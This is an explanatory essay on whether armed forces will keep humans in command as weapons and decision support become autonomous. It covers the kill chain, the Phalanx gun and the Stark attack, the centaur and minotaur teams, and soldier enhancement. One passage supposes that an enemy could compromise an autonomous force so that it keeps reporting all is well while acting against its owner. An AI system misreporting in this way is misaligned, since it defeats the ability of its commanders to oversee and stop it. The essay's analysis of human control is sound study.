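# Will armed forces keep humans in command as combat becomes autonomous?

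## What does it mean for a human to be in command of a fighting machine?

Military autonomy is the ability of weapons and other military equipment to carry out a task without a person directing each step. Navies have relied on it since at least 1980 to shoot down missiles that arrive too fast for a sailor to aim at. Armed forces now also use it in drones and in software that searches surveillance data for targets. Officers, engineers and lawyers disagree about how much of the fighting people will still direct as autonomy spreads. Soldiers today work alongside machines or use drugs and devices to keep up with them, which some analysts regard as a temporary stage before AI systems make the decisions of battle. Others expect commanders to keep their authority over their forces even when they no longer choose each shot.

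Part of the disagreement is about what "control" means. A sailor who aims a gun, an officer who approves a strike from a desk and an admiral who sends a fleet to sea can all say they are in control, each in a different sense.

### The kill chain

US forces divide an attack on a target that turns up during an operation into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers call this the kill chain, a name that The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)* describes as colloquial. The formula dates from a 1996 speech in which General Ronald Fogleman, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, predicted that it would become possible to find, fix or track, and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" came later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000).

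In the first step of an attack on a truck-mounted missile launcher, a person or program monitoring a drone's video notices a vehicle that might be a launcher. Fixing it means establishing where and what it is, which an analyst can do by comparing images and a classifier by matching shapes. Tracking means following it as it moves, which radars have done automatically for decades. At the target step, someone decides whether to attack and with what, after checking the risk to civilians and the rules of engagement (the orders on when a force may shoot). Engaging is the attack itself, with a pilot or guidance system steering the weapon. Assessing means looking at the result and deciding whether to strike again.

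A person or a machine can do any of the six steps in the kill chain, but giving a machine the target step hands over much more control than giving it the tracking step. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, David Deptula, a retired general who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, draws the line between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. That distinction is useful but less clear than it seems, because an officer who approves a strike on a launcher sees the vehicle that the software picked out and may never see the ones it passed over.

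### Levels of war, and three human roles

Many of the decisions behind an attack come before the chain begins. Military writers sort decisions into three levels. At the strategic level, governments and their most senior commanders decide whether to fight, for what ends and within what limits. At the operational level, commanders turn those ends into a campaign by deciding which forces go where and in what order. At the tactical level, crews and units in contact with an enemy do the fighting.

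The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* shows how much the upper levels decide in advance. Air staffs spend 72 to 96 hours preparing each order, which normally covers 24 hours of flying, so about five orders are usually in progress at once, at stages from first guidance to final assessment. For a target known in advance, planners tie the attack to one of the commander's objectives and match a weapon to the target before the crew takes off, which the Air Force calls deliberate targeting. Dynamic targeting, which uses the six-step chain, deals with targets that appear after the day's order is issued.

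A person can operate, control or command a weapon. Operating it means steering, aiming and firing it. Control is broader, and includes directing or approving a particular action while the weapon is in use, without touching it. Commanding means setting the aims and limits of an operation, authorising force, being able to stop it and answering for the result. A general commands artillery without operating it or controlling each shot, as generals did long before guns had computers.

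### Autonomous weapons and the "loop"

The most widely cited definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). It covers any weapon that, once switched on, can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The International Committee of the Red Cross uses nearly the same definition, Outlook India reported in October 2026, and adds that the weapon's sensors detect heat, shape, movement or speed, and its software compares the readings with a stored target profile. Neither definition mentions AI. A weapon with a simple sensor and a fixed rule can qualify, while a drone that uses AI only to navigate does not.

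Under the Pentagon's definition, a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It may find and rank potential targets, time the shot and home in by itself. A "specific group" means something like one particular tank formation, not a type of tank. This limit can be hard to apply in use. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the swarm hunts for them one by one, it is unclear whether the original human choice still covers what it hits.

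Public debate more often describes humans as "in the loop", "on the loop" or "out of the loop". A person in the loop must approve each attack. A person on the loop watches and can stop the weapon. When humans are out of the loop, nobody can intervene after activation. Just Security roughly matches "in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to what the Pentagon calls operator-supervised autonomous weapons.

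The loop test doesn't match the Pentagon's categories for some ordinary weapons. A "fire and forget" missile homes in on its target after launch, and in many cases nobody can call it back. Humans are then out of the loop by that test, but the Pentagon classes the missile as semi-autonomous because a person selected the target before firing. If the missile instead has an AI seeker that looks for its own target after launch, nobody can intervene either, but the person has chosen only a kind of target and a place to look, and the missile selects which object to destroy. "Out of the loop" describes both cases, so the term hides this important difference.

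Michael Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, also complains that speakers confuse two loops. A human is always in the operational loop, because someone authorises the mission and sends the force, but not necessarily in the tactical loop, at the moment of attack. Horowitz would drop the loop terms and speak of human judgment over the use of force. He is right about the confusion, but his preferred term is not neutral, since he worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive and wants the armed forces to adopt autonomy faster. A decision made well before launch would count as human judgment, but it would not meet a demand for control at the moment of attack.

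Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous also depends on how a force uses it. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as able to run a whole mission under an operator's supervision. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, cited by Just Security, the operator still makes the final decision on each target. That makes the drone semi-autonomous in use, though it could potentially serve as an autonomous weapon.

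### A worked example: the Phalanx gun

The Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre Gatling gun that warships carry as a last defence against missiles. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) dates its first installation to 1980, on the carrier Coral Sea, and lists the functions it can perform unaided: search, detect, evaluate, track, engage and assess the kill, which together make up the whole kill chain. It fires 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles and aircraft, so its 1,550-round magazine lasts about twenty seconds.

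The system is designed this way because a crew has so little time to react. A missile flying just below the speed of sound crosses a nautical mile in about six seconds. In January 2024, a missile fired by the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement in Yemen, came within a nautical mile of the destroyer Gravely before the ship's Phalanx destroyed it, according to Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024). In *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an article for the Navy command that builds and maintains its ships, Kunstmann (2025) writes that guns of this class are made to respond automatically, faster than humans can react.

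The gun has two main modes. In manual mode, it detects an object, classifies it as a threat and recommends firing, but the operator fires. In automatic mode, the computer also does the firing, though an operator can override it. Horowitz writes that crews normally keep the gun under direct human control and switch to automatic when more threats are coming in than a person can follow.

| Decision | Manual mode | Automatic mode |
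|---|---|---|
| Where the ship goes and when it may use force | Government and senior commanders | Government and senior commanders |
| Whether the gun is on, and in which mode | Captain or watch officer | Captain or watch officer |
| Which objects to follow | Gun's radar and computer | Gun's radar and computer |
| Whether an object is a threat | Gun's computer | Gun's computer |
| Whether to fire | Operator | Gun's computer, unless the operator overrides it |

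Only the last row changes. Turning a switch changes the same gun from semi-autonomous to autonomous and moves its operator from in the loop to on the loop.

An Iraqi jet's attack on the American frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf on 17 May 1987 showed how much depends on the setting a crew chooses for an automatic weapon. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, published a year later, reconstructs the evening. A surveillance aircraft had told the ship about the jet at eight o'clock. At 9:02 the jet's radar locked on to the Stark for several seconds. At 9:03 a radar operator asked to send a standard radio warning, and Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, the officer running the ship's weapons, told him to wait. At 9:05 the jet turned towards the ship, and the watch in the operations room missed it. The jet fired its first missile at 9:07. At about 9:08 the crew put the Phalanx on standby, a setting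 in which it searched but did not fire. The missile hit at 9:09, a second hit within half a minute, and 37 sailors died.

The captain, Glenn Brindel, gave a somewhat different account, saying that he had kept the gun in manual so that it would not fire on friendly aircraft or ships, and that he had no time to switch. An industry source in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* doubted that friendly fire was the reason, since crews can program the gun to search only for objects moving at the speed of a rocket. Automatic mode might not have saved the ship anyway, because the missiles came in near the edge of the gun's field of fire and the U.S. Naval Institute found no indication that the gun's radar detected them.

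All three levels of war influenced how that gun was set. Washington treated Iraq almost as an ally. The regional naval command told captains that they could defend themselves, but it also worried that one might fire rashly on an Iraqi aircraft, which may have encouraged restraint. The ship's officers left the gun out of automatic mode. Navy investigators later blamed the captain's leadership and the readiness of his watch.

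A crew that switches a Phalanx gun to automatic is allowing it to fire whenever certain conditions are met, not ordering it to fire. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* recounts that when a missile approached the battleship Missouri in 1991, her crew set all four of her Phalanxes to engage automatically, and none of them fired. People can also choose the wrong target. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* describes an exercise in which the crew of a Japanese destroyer targeted an American attack aircraft instead of the practice target, and their Phalanx shot it down.

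On balance, a ship's crew remains in command of a Phalanx in automatic mode, even though it no longer approves each shot. People have set the gun's purpose and limits, which are to protect the ship from fast incoming objects at a range of roughly a mile. A captain has authorised its use and will answer for what it does. The crew's power to stop it is weaker, because an engagement lasts a few seconds and a sailor is unlikely to switch the gun off before a mistaken burst does damage.

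The Phalanx is also close to the easiest case, because it covers a small patch of sky, faces few kinds of target and has a crew standing next to it. In one of Horowitz's harder cases, an uncrewed aircraft sent to destroy enemy bombers would choose among them far from the commander who authorised the mission. In another, an autonomous tank would meet so many kinds of object and situation that he expects it to need close oversight and a narrow task, unless AI advances a great deal. He argues that the less cluttered the battlefield, the easier it is to let a weapon select targets without weakening anyone's responsibility.

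### Enhancement and decision support

When a crew reacts too slowly, one solution is to let the gun fire on its own, and another is human enhancement. The term covers drugs, worn devices, implants and interfaces that raise a healthy soldier's abilities above their normal level. Examples include a stimulant that keeps a watch officer alert through the night and a headset that reads brain signals. A decision-support system instead changes the information the soldier receives. It is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or plans and leaves the formal choice to a person.

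On the Stark, enhancement might have made the lieutenant sharp enough to notice the jet's turn at 9:05, while decision support would have been a program that flagged the turn for him. The ship did have a simple aid of this kind, an audible alarm for incoming missiles, but the operator had switched it off because, he said, it went off too easily and distracted him.

Both approaches formally keep a person in the decision, but they do not determine how much that person still decides. According to a 2026 article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, published Australian doctrine does not yet set the standard a commander should have to meet when an AI system has written the recommendation and the whole cycle takes less than 90 seconds.

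### Three things that can be lost

A claim that machines are taking over war can refer to the loss of human operation, approval or command. People lose operation when they stop steering, aiming and firing, which has already gone a long way with guided weapons that fly themselves to a target somebody picked. They lose approval when no person approves each attack before it happens, as with the Phalanx in automatic mode. They lose command when they no longer set the aims and limits, authorise the force, have the means to stop it or answer for the outcome.

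Humans can lose command before they lose approval. An officer who signs every strike that a program proposes, with no time to examine any of them, still formally approves each strike but is losing command. The two losses also require different evidence. A count of drones that pick their own targets measures how far human approval has disappeared, but not who set the boundaries they fly in. To show a loss of command, one would have to find operations whose aims or limits no person had really set, attacks that nobody could stop, or results for which no one could be held accountable.

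## Why would enhanced soldiers be only a stage on the way to machine control?

The worry that war is becoming too fast for people is older than today's AI. Thomas Adams, a retired Army colonel, described war as leaving "human space" in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* (2001), an article in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters* that writers on military autonomy still cite. He took the term from the analyst Robert Bunker, who used it for the battlefield that people can perceive with their own senses. For most of history, soldiers had thrown things at enemies they could see or hear, and gunpowder only helped them throw harder. With radar, crews began firing at green marks on a screen. Later, cruise missiles flew missions that had once needed a pilot, and guns such as the Phalanx could carry out a whole engagement on their own.

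Adams thought the person in the loop was already becoming a supervisor who steps in only when the system malfunctions. The Dish's *The Robots Are Coming* (2009) reprints a passage by the military analyst P. W. Singer in which Adams predicts weapons "too fast, too small, too numerous" for people to direct. He thought the new technologies were leading somewhere "we may not want to go, but probably are unable to avoid".

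Official timetables at the time were much too optimistic. Adams cited a US Senate committee that in 2000 wanted a third of deep-strike aircraft to fly without pilots within ten years, and a third of ground combat vehicles to run without crews within fifteen. Both deadlines passed with people still aboard nearly all of these aircraft and vehicles.

Later writers have called this expectation "hyperwar" and "battlefield singularity". In hyperwar, according to *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, humans may make almost no decisions in the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Chinese scholars use "battlefield singularity" for the point at which the pace of war outruns human control. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, discussed the idea with the careers charity 80,000 Hours in December 2025.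 In War Room (2026), an Army War College publication, Hill and Gerras argue that AI-enabled kill chains will overload the people who are supposed to decide. In *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, Zweibelson (2023) extends the claim from speed to ability. He writes that people remained the only decision-makers in war through the arrival of the stirrup, the firearm and the atomic bomb, but that AI that matches or exceeds human thinking may displace them.

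### The argument in five steps

Adams was mainly concerned with speed and complexity. The bridge argument adds an account of the years before machines take over, when drugs, implants and human-machine teams keep people useful. Put together from these writers, it runs as follows:

1. Combat speeds up, so a decision has to come sooner to be worth anything.
2. Enhancement and teaming raise human performance for a time.
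3. Machine ability keeps rising, while human ability levels off.
4. Beyond some point, the human in the team adds delay and little else.
5. Rivalry punishes whichever side keeps the delay.

Armed forces would then take people out of battlefield decisions whether they wanted to or not.

The first four steps are empirical claims, but partly forecasts. The evidence that combat is speeding up is good but covers a narrow field. Air and missile defences such as the Phalanx already work at machine speed, but Scharre notes that forces have not widely used these systems' automatic modes in conflicts. He expects that fighting at machine speed along a whole front is still several decades away.

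Enhancement seems to produce some gains. *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?* (Herr, 2015) cites an Air Force experiment in which a weak electric current through the scalp kept people attentive during a 40-minute screen-watching task. But no experiment on soldiers can show that such gains are temporary, because that depends on how quickly machines improve.

Machines have improved quickly. In 2023 Scharre said that the previous two years had surprised him, and cited GPT-4's human-level results on the bar exam. Models are far stronger now. The claim that human ability levels off is doubtful. Herr points out that a machine's real competitor is a person with a computer, and that this team gets better whenever computers do. To take over, machines would have to outpace the team as well as the unaided human. Most of the argument therefore depends on step four, the claim that the person stops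 contributing.

A short calculation shows what that would involve. Let *c* be the share of decisions in which the person corrects a machine's error, and *s* the share in which the person spoils something the machine had right. If each error costs *L* and the delay costs *D* per decision, keeping the person pays only when

(*c* − *s*) × *L* > *D*.

Faster combat raises *D*. More accurate machines leave fewer errors for people to correct, which lowers *c*. But where a single mistake would be catastrophic, *L* is so large that even a slight advantage from human review justifies a long wait. The same armed force could therefore sensibly remove people from missile defence but keep them in decisions about nuclear weapons.

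The claim about rivalry is different because it predicts what governments will do under pressure. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, asked how his country would respond if competitors "go to Terminators" whose decisions are worse but faster. No war has yet shown what would happen. Work also assumes that speed can make up for bad decisions, which is true when shooting down a missile but much less obviously true when choosing where to send an army.

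### Centaurs, minotaurs and full replacement

People who accept that machines will do more of the fighting still disagree about where the process ends. Scharre argues for the centaur, a team in which a human makes the decisions and machines carry them out. *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (Sparrow and Henschke, 2023) summarises his argument before disputing it. Machines take in large amounts of data, react fast and strike precisely, while people cope better with unexpected situations and moral choices, so in most roles the two together should do better than either alone. One of his examples is the American C-RAM, a radar-guided Gatling gun that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds. It could fire without a human, but doctrine requires an operator to authorise each engagement to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces.

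The philosophers Sparrow and Henschke expect the reverse in much of land and naval warfare, with AI making the decisions and humans carrying them out. They call such a team a minotaur, after the monster with a bull's head and a man's body. Early AI researchers expected chess and mathematics to be the hard problems, but perception, movement and handling objects proved much harder. Software can now integrate feeds from drones, satellites and helmet cameras to pick out enemy vehicles, but robots still struggle with mud, snow and rubble. On this view, an army that wants to replace people with machines will find it easier to replace the officer who ranks the targets than the soldiers who drag the gun into position. Similarly, a warship's computer may plot the route and run the air defences while sailors load the weapons and service the engines.

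Some workplaces already run this way. In Amazon's warehouses, software tells workers through handheld devices what to collect and where to find it. The software has goods stored wherever they can be collected fastest, not in fixed places, so the workers couldn't find anything without it. Logistics software also assigns routes to long-haul truck drivers and monitors how they drive.

Machines could come to control soldiers without giving formal orders. The US Army has been developing a headset that shows soldiers tactical data, and in 2022 it asked industry about AI to detect targets, help plan missions and make tactical predictions. Officially, all of this is advice. Sparrow and Henschke argue that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, will make soldiers reluctant to contradict it. Contradicting it may also be a mistake if the system draws on dozens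 of sensors and the soldier can see only one street. If overruling the machine puts the squad at risk, soldiers will in effect have to treat its advice as an order.

The warehouse comparison is weaker than the argument about headsets, because Amazon designed the building around the software and nobody inside is trying to deceive it. The minotaur also depends on robots continuing to lag behind AI. If they catch up, soldiers who carry out a machine's decisions are themselves only a stage before full replacement, when machines both decide and act. Sparrow and Henschke warn that software good enough to get a robot through a ruined city might also be good enough to plan the operation.

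Sparrow and Henschke suspect that the Phalanx and C-RAM are already minotaurs, since their operators are unlikely to overrule them. This is compatible with the view that a ship's captain still commands a Phalanx in automatic mode because, as they acknowledge, the label depends on where one draws the boundary of the team. The gun and its operator may be a minotaur, while the gun, the operator and the captain who chose the mode are a centaur. An AI squad leader could likewise serve under a human officer, and an AI general under an elected government.

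### What Scharre and Sparrow disagree about

Scharre and Sparrow debated the two images in June 2023 on the U.S. Army War College podcast *AI* (2023). Scharre conceded that the minotaur was a compelling image, if a creepy one, and that office work had turned out easier to automate than emptying a bin. But he disputed that the outcome is beyond human control. He said that societies choose how to use a technology, and that facial recognition, for example, serves very different purposes in China and the United States.

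Sparrow replied that in practice a military may have little choice but to adopt AI command if an enemy has done so, or if it believes that an enemy has. He also thought the change would be hard to reverse. Generals who no longer fight real wars would lose the skill, so a force could not count on bringing them back if the enemy's machines proved better than its own.

Both men also gave reasons to expect slow adoption. Sparrow used to ask people who said AI would outperform humans whether they would build the next fleet of submarines with no room for a crew, and few would. Scharre said AI took about 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget, even though a recent defense secretary had called AI his top priority. He attributed some of the delay to professional identity, which had also led sailors who worked the rigging to resist steam and cavalry officers to resist the tank.

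Scharre drew on computer games to predict that machines might take over tactics well before strategy. In StarCraft II and Dota 2, AI players command the same units as human players, so their advantage lies in processing information and making decisions. Their small-unit tactics were so quick and precise that developers had to slow the programs down to study anything else. The programs also make long-term moves that people don't understand until much later in the game. Scharre thought armed forces might adopt AI for its speed but be reluctant to use it for strategies that seem strange to them.

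The two views are closer than their metaphors suggest. Sparrow expected a mixture of centaurs and minotaurs, with machines dominant in space and under the sea and infantry combat remaining human for a long time. He would never let a machine choose when to start a war. He thought that people will, at some level, keep as much authority over war as they have ever had over the great events of history.

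By December 2025, Scharre's picture of a distant future war resembled Sparrow's more than his own centaur model. People would act like coaches on the sidelines, adjusting the guidance to swarms of drones but unable to intervene in real time. A coach doesn't approve each play but still sets the aims. A coach can also call a timeout, but Scharre sees no equivalent in war. Financial exchanges halt trading when prices swing too violently, but two enemies have no shared mechanism for halting combat. People in the coach's role would therefore lose part of command, which includes being able to stop an operation.

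### Chess: a bridge that lasted at least a decade

Scharre's centaur comes from chess, which has already gone through the whole sequence the bridge argument predicts. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, narrowly beat IBM's Deep Blue in 1996 and lost to it in 1997. He then organised what he called Advanced Chess, in which each side paired a person with a computer. According to Herr, people with fairly simple programs dominated chess supercomputers, and novices who were good at handling computers beat grandmasters who also had computers.

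The largest tournaments of this type were eight "freestyle" events between 2005 and 2008, which Regan lists in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. Shoresh and Loewenstein write in *Modeling the Centaur* that mixed teams outperformed both the best humans and the best machines at these events. So people were still contributing about a decade after the best human had lost to a machine.

In chess, teams of a human and a computer no longer outperform computers alone. "The human just gets in the way," Scharre said in the 2023 debate. Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) explains that even when human help was useful, the person usually added little chess judgment and mainly decided which program to trust when two disagreed. Then the programs became so strong that this choice stopped mattering. It began to matter again when engines built on different principles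 appeared, but by then a program was making it. This casts doubt on Kasparov's later suggestion, which Scharre described, that people should become shepherds who pick the right AI for each job, since a machine could learn to pick the right engine too.

In principle, a human-machine chess team need never do worse than its engine, because the human can always play the engine's move. Some followers of correspondence chess, where players may take days over a move, argue that a careful human can still improve on the engine's choices. A soldier with seconds to decide would have little chance to do so.

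Chess has fixed rules, a board that both sides can see and a result that nobody disputes, so programs can practise on the real game millions of times. Sparrow and Henschke accept that war is different. They say that machines would already direct it better than people if it only involved moving units on a screen, but that weapons, units, terrain and populations are difficult to represent accurately in a simulation. Chess shows that teams of humans and machines can be temporary, but it can't be used to predict how long they will last in war.

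### A test across 106 experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, offer much broader evidence. They screened 5,126 papers and kept 74 that reported how well people did alone, an AI did alone, and the two did together. These papers covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and the participants included doctors, students and paid online workers. The review measures differences in performance with Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. A value of 0.2 is considered small and 0.5 medium.

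| What the human-AI team was compared with | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Whichever was better alone, human or AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in tasks of choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in tasks of creating something open-ended | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where humans alone beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
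| The same, where the AI alone beat humans | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Adding an AI to a person usually improved the results, but adding a person to an AI that outperformed them usually made the results worse. The last two rows matter most for the bridge argument. One set of experiments used the same design for several tasks, including two in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, while people spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with it. In the calculation above, *c* − *s* was 17 points for birds and minus 4 for reviews, so people were not worth consulting about the reviews even with unlimited time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the machine.

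The bridge argument requires only that the human adds delay, but here the human also adds errors. If AI overtakes people at a military task, that task would presumably move from the second-to-last row of the table to the last. This is an inference, because the experiments compare different tasks and do not follow any one of them as AI improves.

In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave advice and the human made the final choice. Decision-support software for commanders works the same way. Advocates of the centaur, however, usually mean a division of labour in which each side does the part it is better at. Only three of the experiments assigned the human and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average effect was positive, at 0.22, but the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so they don't establish whether dividing the work helps or hurts. Results also vary greatly between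 experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that laboratory set-ups may not resemble practical use.

A later re-analysis of the same 74 papers suggests that the experiments gave people little chance to learn to work with AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) found that a typical study gave people one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no information about whether they had been right. Only ten of the 74 told participants the correct answers. Teams given this feedback averaged 0.12 against the better of human or AI alone, compared with −0.17 for teams without it, though neither figure is clearly different from zero.

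The contrast was sharper when the AI also explained its advice. The average was 0.30 with explanations and feedback, though with a wide margin of error, and −0.31 with explanations alone. People may need to see outcomes before they can tell a sound explanation from a merely plausible one. Berger and colleagues stress that the link with feedback is only a correlation, since no study varied feedback deliberately.

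If they are right, training could keep mixed teams competitive for longer. Soldiers can get such feedback in exercises, but in war it is often late or wrong, as when smoke hides whether a strike hit the right building. One result in the re-analysis also helps the other side. In three studies with data on each trial, participants who had useful signals learned to align themselves with an AI that was better than they were. Such a team improves because the person defers more, and a person who always defers no longer makes decisions.

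### The missile age, and other reasons for doubt

Military planners have declared human skill obsolete before. Herr, writing in the US military journal Joint Force Quarterly, recalls that in the 1960s the US Navy and Air Force expected radar and air-to-air missiles to end close combat between aircraft. They largely stopped teaching it and bought the F-4 fighter without an internal gun. In the first half of the air war over Vietnam, both services lost one aircraft for every two they shot down.

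By 1969 the Air Force and the Navy were both looking for a remedy. The Air Force blamed the technology and improved its missiles and aircraft. The Navy blamed training and set up the school known as TOPGUN, where pilots practised realistic air combat. From 1970 to 1973 the Navy shot down more than twelve aircraft for each one it lost, while the Air Force's ratio did not improve. The services may have differed in more than their training, but this is still a striking case of a new weapon making human skill more valuable just after experts had dismissed that skill.

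Defenders of the bridge argument can reply that the planners were wrong about the date, and that a missile's poor performance in 1966 is weak evidence about one built fifty years later. Herr's own forecasts have also held up poorly. He expected people to remain well ahead of computers in the highest-level thinking in 2030. He relied on Advanced Chess as proof that the human brain still gave a major advantage, and on the inability of driverless cars to pick out a traffic light unaided. His history is still a good reason not to cut training because of a forecast, particularly if Sparrow is right that lost skills would be hard to recover.

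Herr's second argument holds even if people are no cleverer than machines. If cyber weapons become as effective as their supporters expect, an enemy could turn an autonomous force against its owner's purposes, and a compromised machine might keep reporting that all was well. A person nearby might notice. He gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a new satellite system reported a handful of incoming American nuclear missiles. Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would be much larger, and ground radars had detected nothing. He correctly reported a false alarm; the satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from clouds.

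Petrov's contribution was to doubt the whole system, which is different from being more accurate than it on an ordinary day. With nuclear retaliation at stake, a few minutes' delay did little harm by comparison. Scharre uses the same episode to argue that an automated system would have done whatever its programmers had told it to do. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, wondered whether that is still true, since current language models can consider context and the consequences of a mistake. Her doubt is reasonable, but Herr's worry remains that an enemy might have corrupted the machine, even if it could reason as Petrov did.

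More recent writers defend the centaur by arguing that military technology extends what people can do. *Human, Machine, War*, a book reviewed by NDU Press (2025), holds that technology used well complements human judgment and does not simply replace it. The reviewer thought two AI models, GPT-4 and Claude Opus, had summed up the book's argument best.

That is probably right as a description of most armed forces today. But the bridge argument also predicts a period in which machines make soldiers more capable, so examples of soldiers benefiting from AI can't show which view is correct. A better test would compare human-AI teams with the AI alone on the same military task, and repeat the comparison as the AI improved. If the teams kept their lead, the centaur would look durable, although in chess that lead disappeared.

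## How far can enhancement speed up or improve a soldier's decisions?

The bridge argument assumes that enhancement will keep people useful in battle for a time. How long depends on whether it improves the slow part of a decision. Official studies have been optimistic. In *Cyborg Soldier 2050*, an assessment for the Pentagon, Emanuel, Walper and colleagues (2019) judged four technologies feasible by 2050: better eyes, better hearing, a bodysuit that controls muscles with light, and a two-way link between brain and computer. They expected gradual gains from the first three but thought the brain link would be revolutionary, letting soldiers exchange data directly with drones and with each other. They thought this might even dispel the "fog" of war. That is doubtful, because much of the fog comes from an enemy who hides and deceives, and a faster link carries false information just as quickly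 as true.

In 2021 British and German defence planners published *Human Augmentation – The Dawn of a New Paradigm*, which described the person as a military platform, like a ship or an aircraft. They expected augmentation to bind people and machines together. By October 2025 the results were still patchy. *Augmentation Nation*, a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center (Davis, Dajee and Bhayana, 2025), found that American work was scattered across civilian and military bodies, with no single strategy for getting it from the laboratory to the field.

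### Drugs, stimulation and worn devices

Davis and colleagues separate optimisation, which brings people up to their biological limit, from enhancement, which takes them past it. Most of what armed forces already use is optimisation.

Stimulants are the clearest case. Amphetamines and modafinil, a drug for narcolepsy, raise levels of brain chemicals, such as dopamine, that keep a person alert. The US Air Force has long issued stimulants for long missions and sleeping pills for the rest periods around them. In a 2004 study by Air Force researchers, F-117 pilots who stayed awake for 37 hours flew a simulator better on modafinil than on a placebo. The drug restored some of the performance they had lost to sleeplessness, but it does not make a rested pilot think faster. Alertness is also different from judgement. In April 2002, an American F-16 pilot on a long night mission over Afghanistan bombed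 Canadian troops who were training near Kandahar, killing four. Defence lawyers blamed Air Force-issued amphetamines, but the Air Force denied that they were the cause.

Electrical stimulation is less mature. One method passes a weak current through the scalp, another uses magnetic pulses, and a third stimulates the vagus nerve, which links the brain to the heart, lungs and gut. The Air Force's screen-watching experiment used scalp current, but only for a narrow task. In *Moving at WARP Speed Toward Developing the Cyborg Soldier*, Giordano and DiEuliis (2025), who also worked on the 2019 Pentagon study, think vagus nerve stimulation is perhaps the method the military could add soonest to the body sensors some soldiers already wear. Of the two methods that work through the skull, they judge scalp current more practical in the field because the generators are light and portable. Magnetic stimulators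 are bulkier and would suit a command post.

American special operations forces wear a monitoring system with 25 miniature sensors that track heart rate, stress, fatigue and exposure to hazards. Giordano and DiEuliis propose connecting it to stimulators and drug dispensers, so that a soldier whose concentration flagged would automatically receive a current through the scalp. They give no trial results for such a system. For now, the sensors only monitor soldiers, though they may well improve decisions by showing commanders who needs rest.

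Exoskeletons, powered frames that share the load on a soldier's legs and back, mainly help soldiers carry things. They barely affect decisions, though a less tired soldier may think more clearly. Davis and colleagues report that soldiers have tried them in combat simulations. If Sparrow and Henschke are right that AI will replace officers before it replaces the soldiers who drag the gun, exoskeletons will help with physical work that people still do after AI has taken over command.

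An augmented-reality headset affects decisions more directly. It lays maps, sensor images and the positions of other troops over what the wearer sees, so the wearer doesn't have to look down at a screen and can see things the naked eye would miss. In January 2023 the Pentagon's testing office reported that most soldiers in a field trial of the US Army's version had suffered physical symptoms, including headaches, eyestrain and nausea. Microsoft, which built the headset, handed the programme over to Anduril in 2025.

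### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface records the electrical activity of neurons and uses software to turn it into commands. The user first attempts or imagines a set of movements while the software learns which pattern of activity goes with each. The software can then recognise those patterns and move a cursor or click a button. Electrodes inside the brain pick up clearer signals than electrodes on the scalp, but they require surgery, which few healthy soldiers would agree to.

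In 2018 DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, announced its N3 programme to develop brain-machine interfaces that don't require surgery. *Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology* describes the aim as a portable two-way interface for able-bodied service members, who might use it to control drones or defend computer networks. *Six Paths to the Nonsurgical Future of Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2019) names the six teams DARPA funded. One of them, led by the research company Battelle, planned to inject tiny magnetoelectric particles, steer them to the right part of the brain with a magnet, and communicate with them from outside the skull. The team reached the second of three phases, but human trials were not due until the third.

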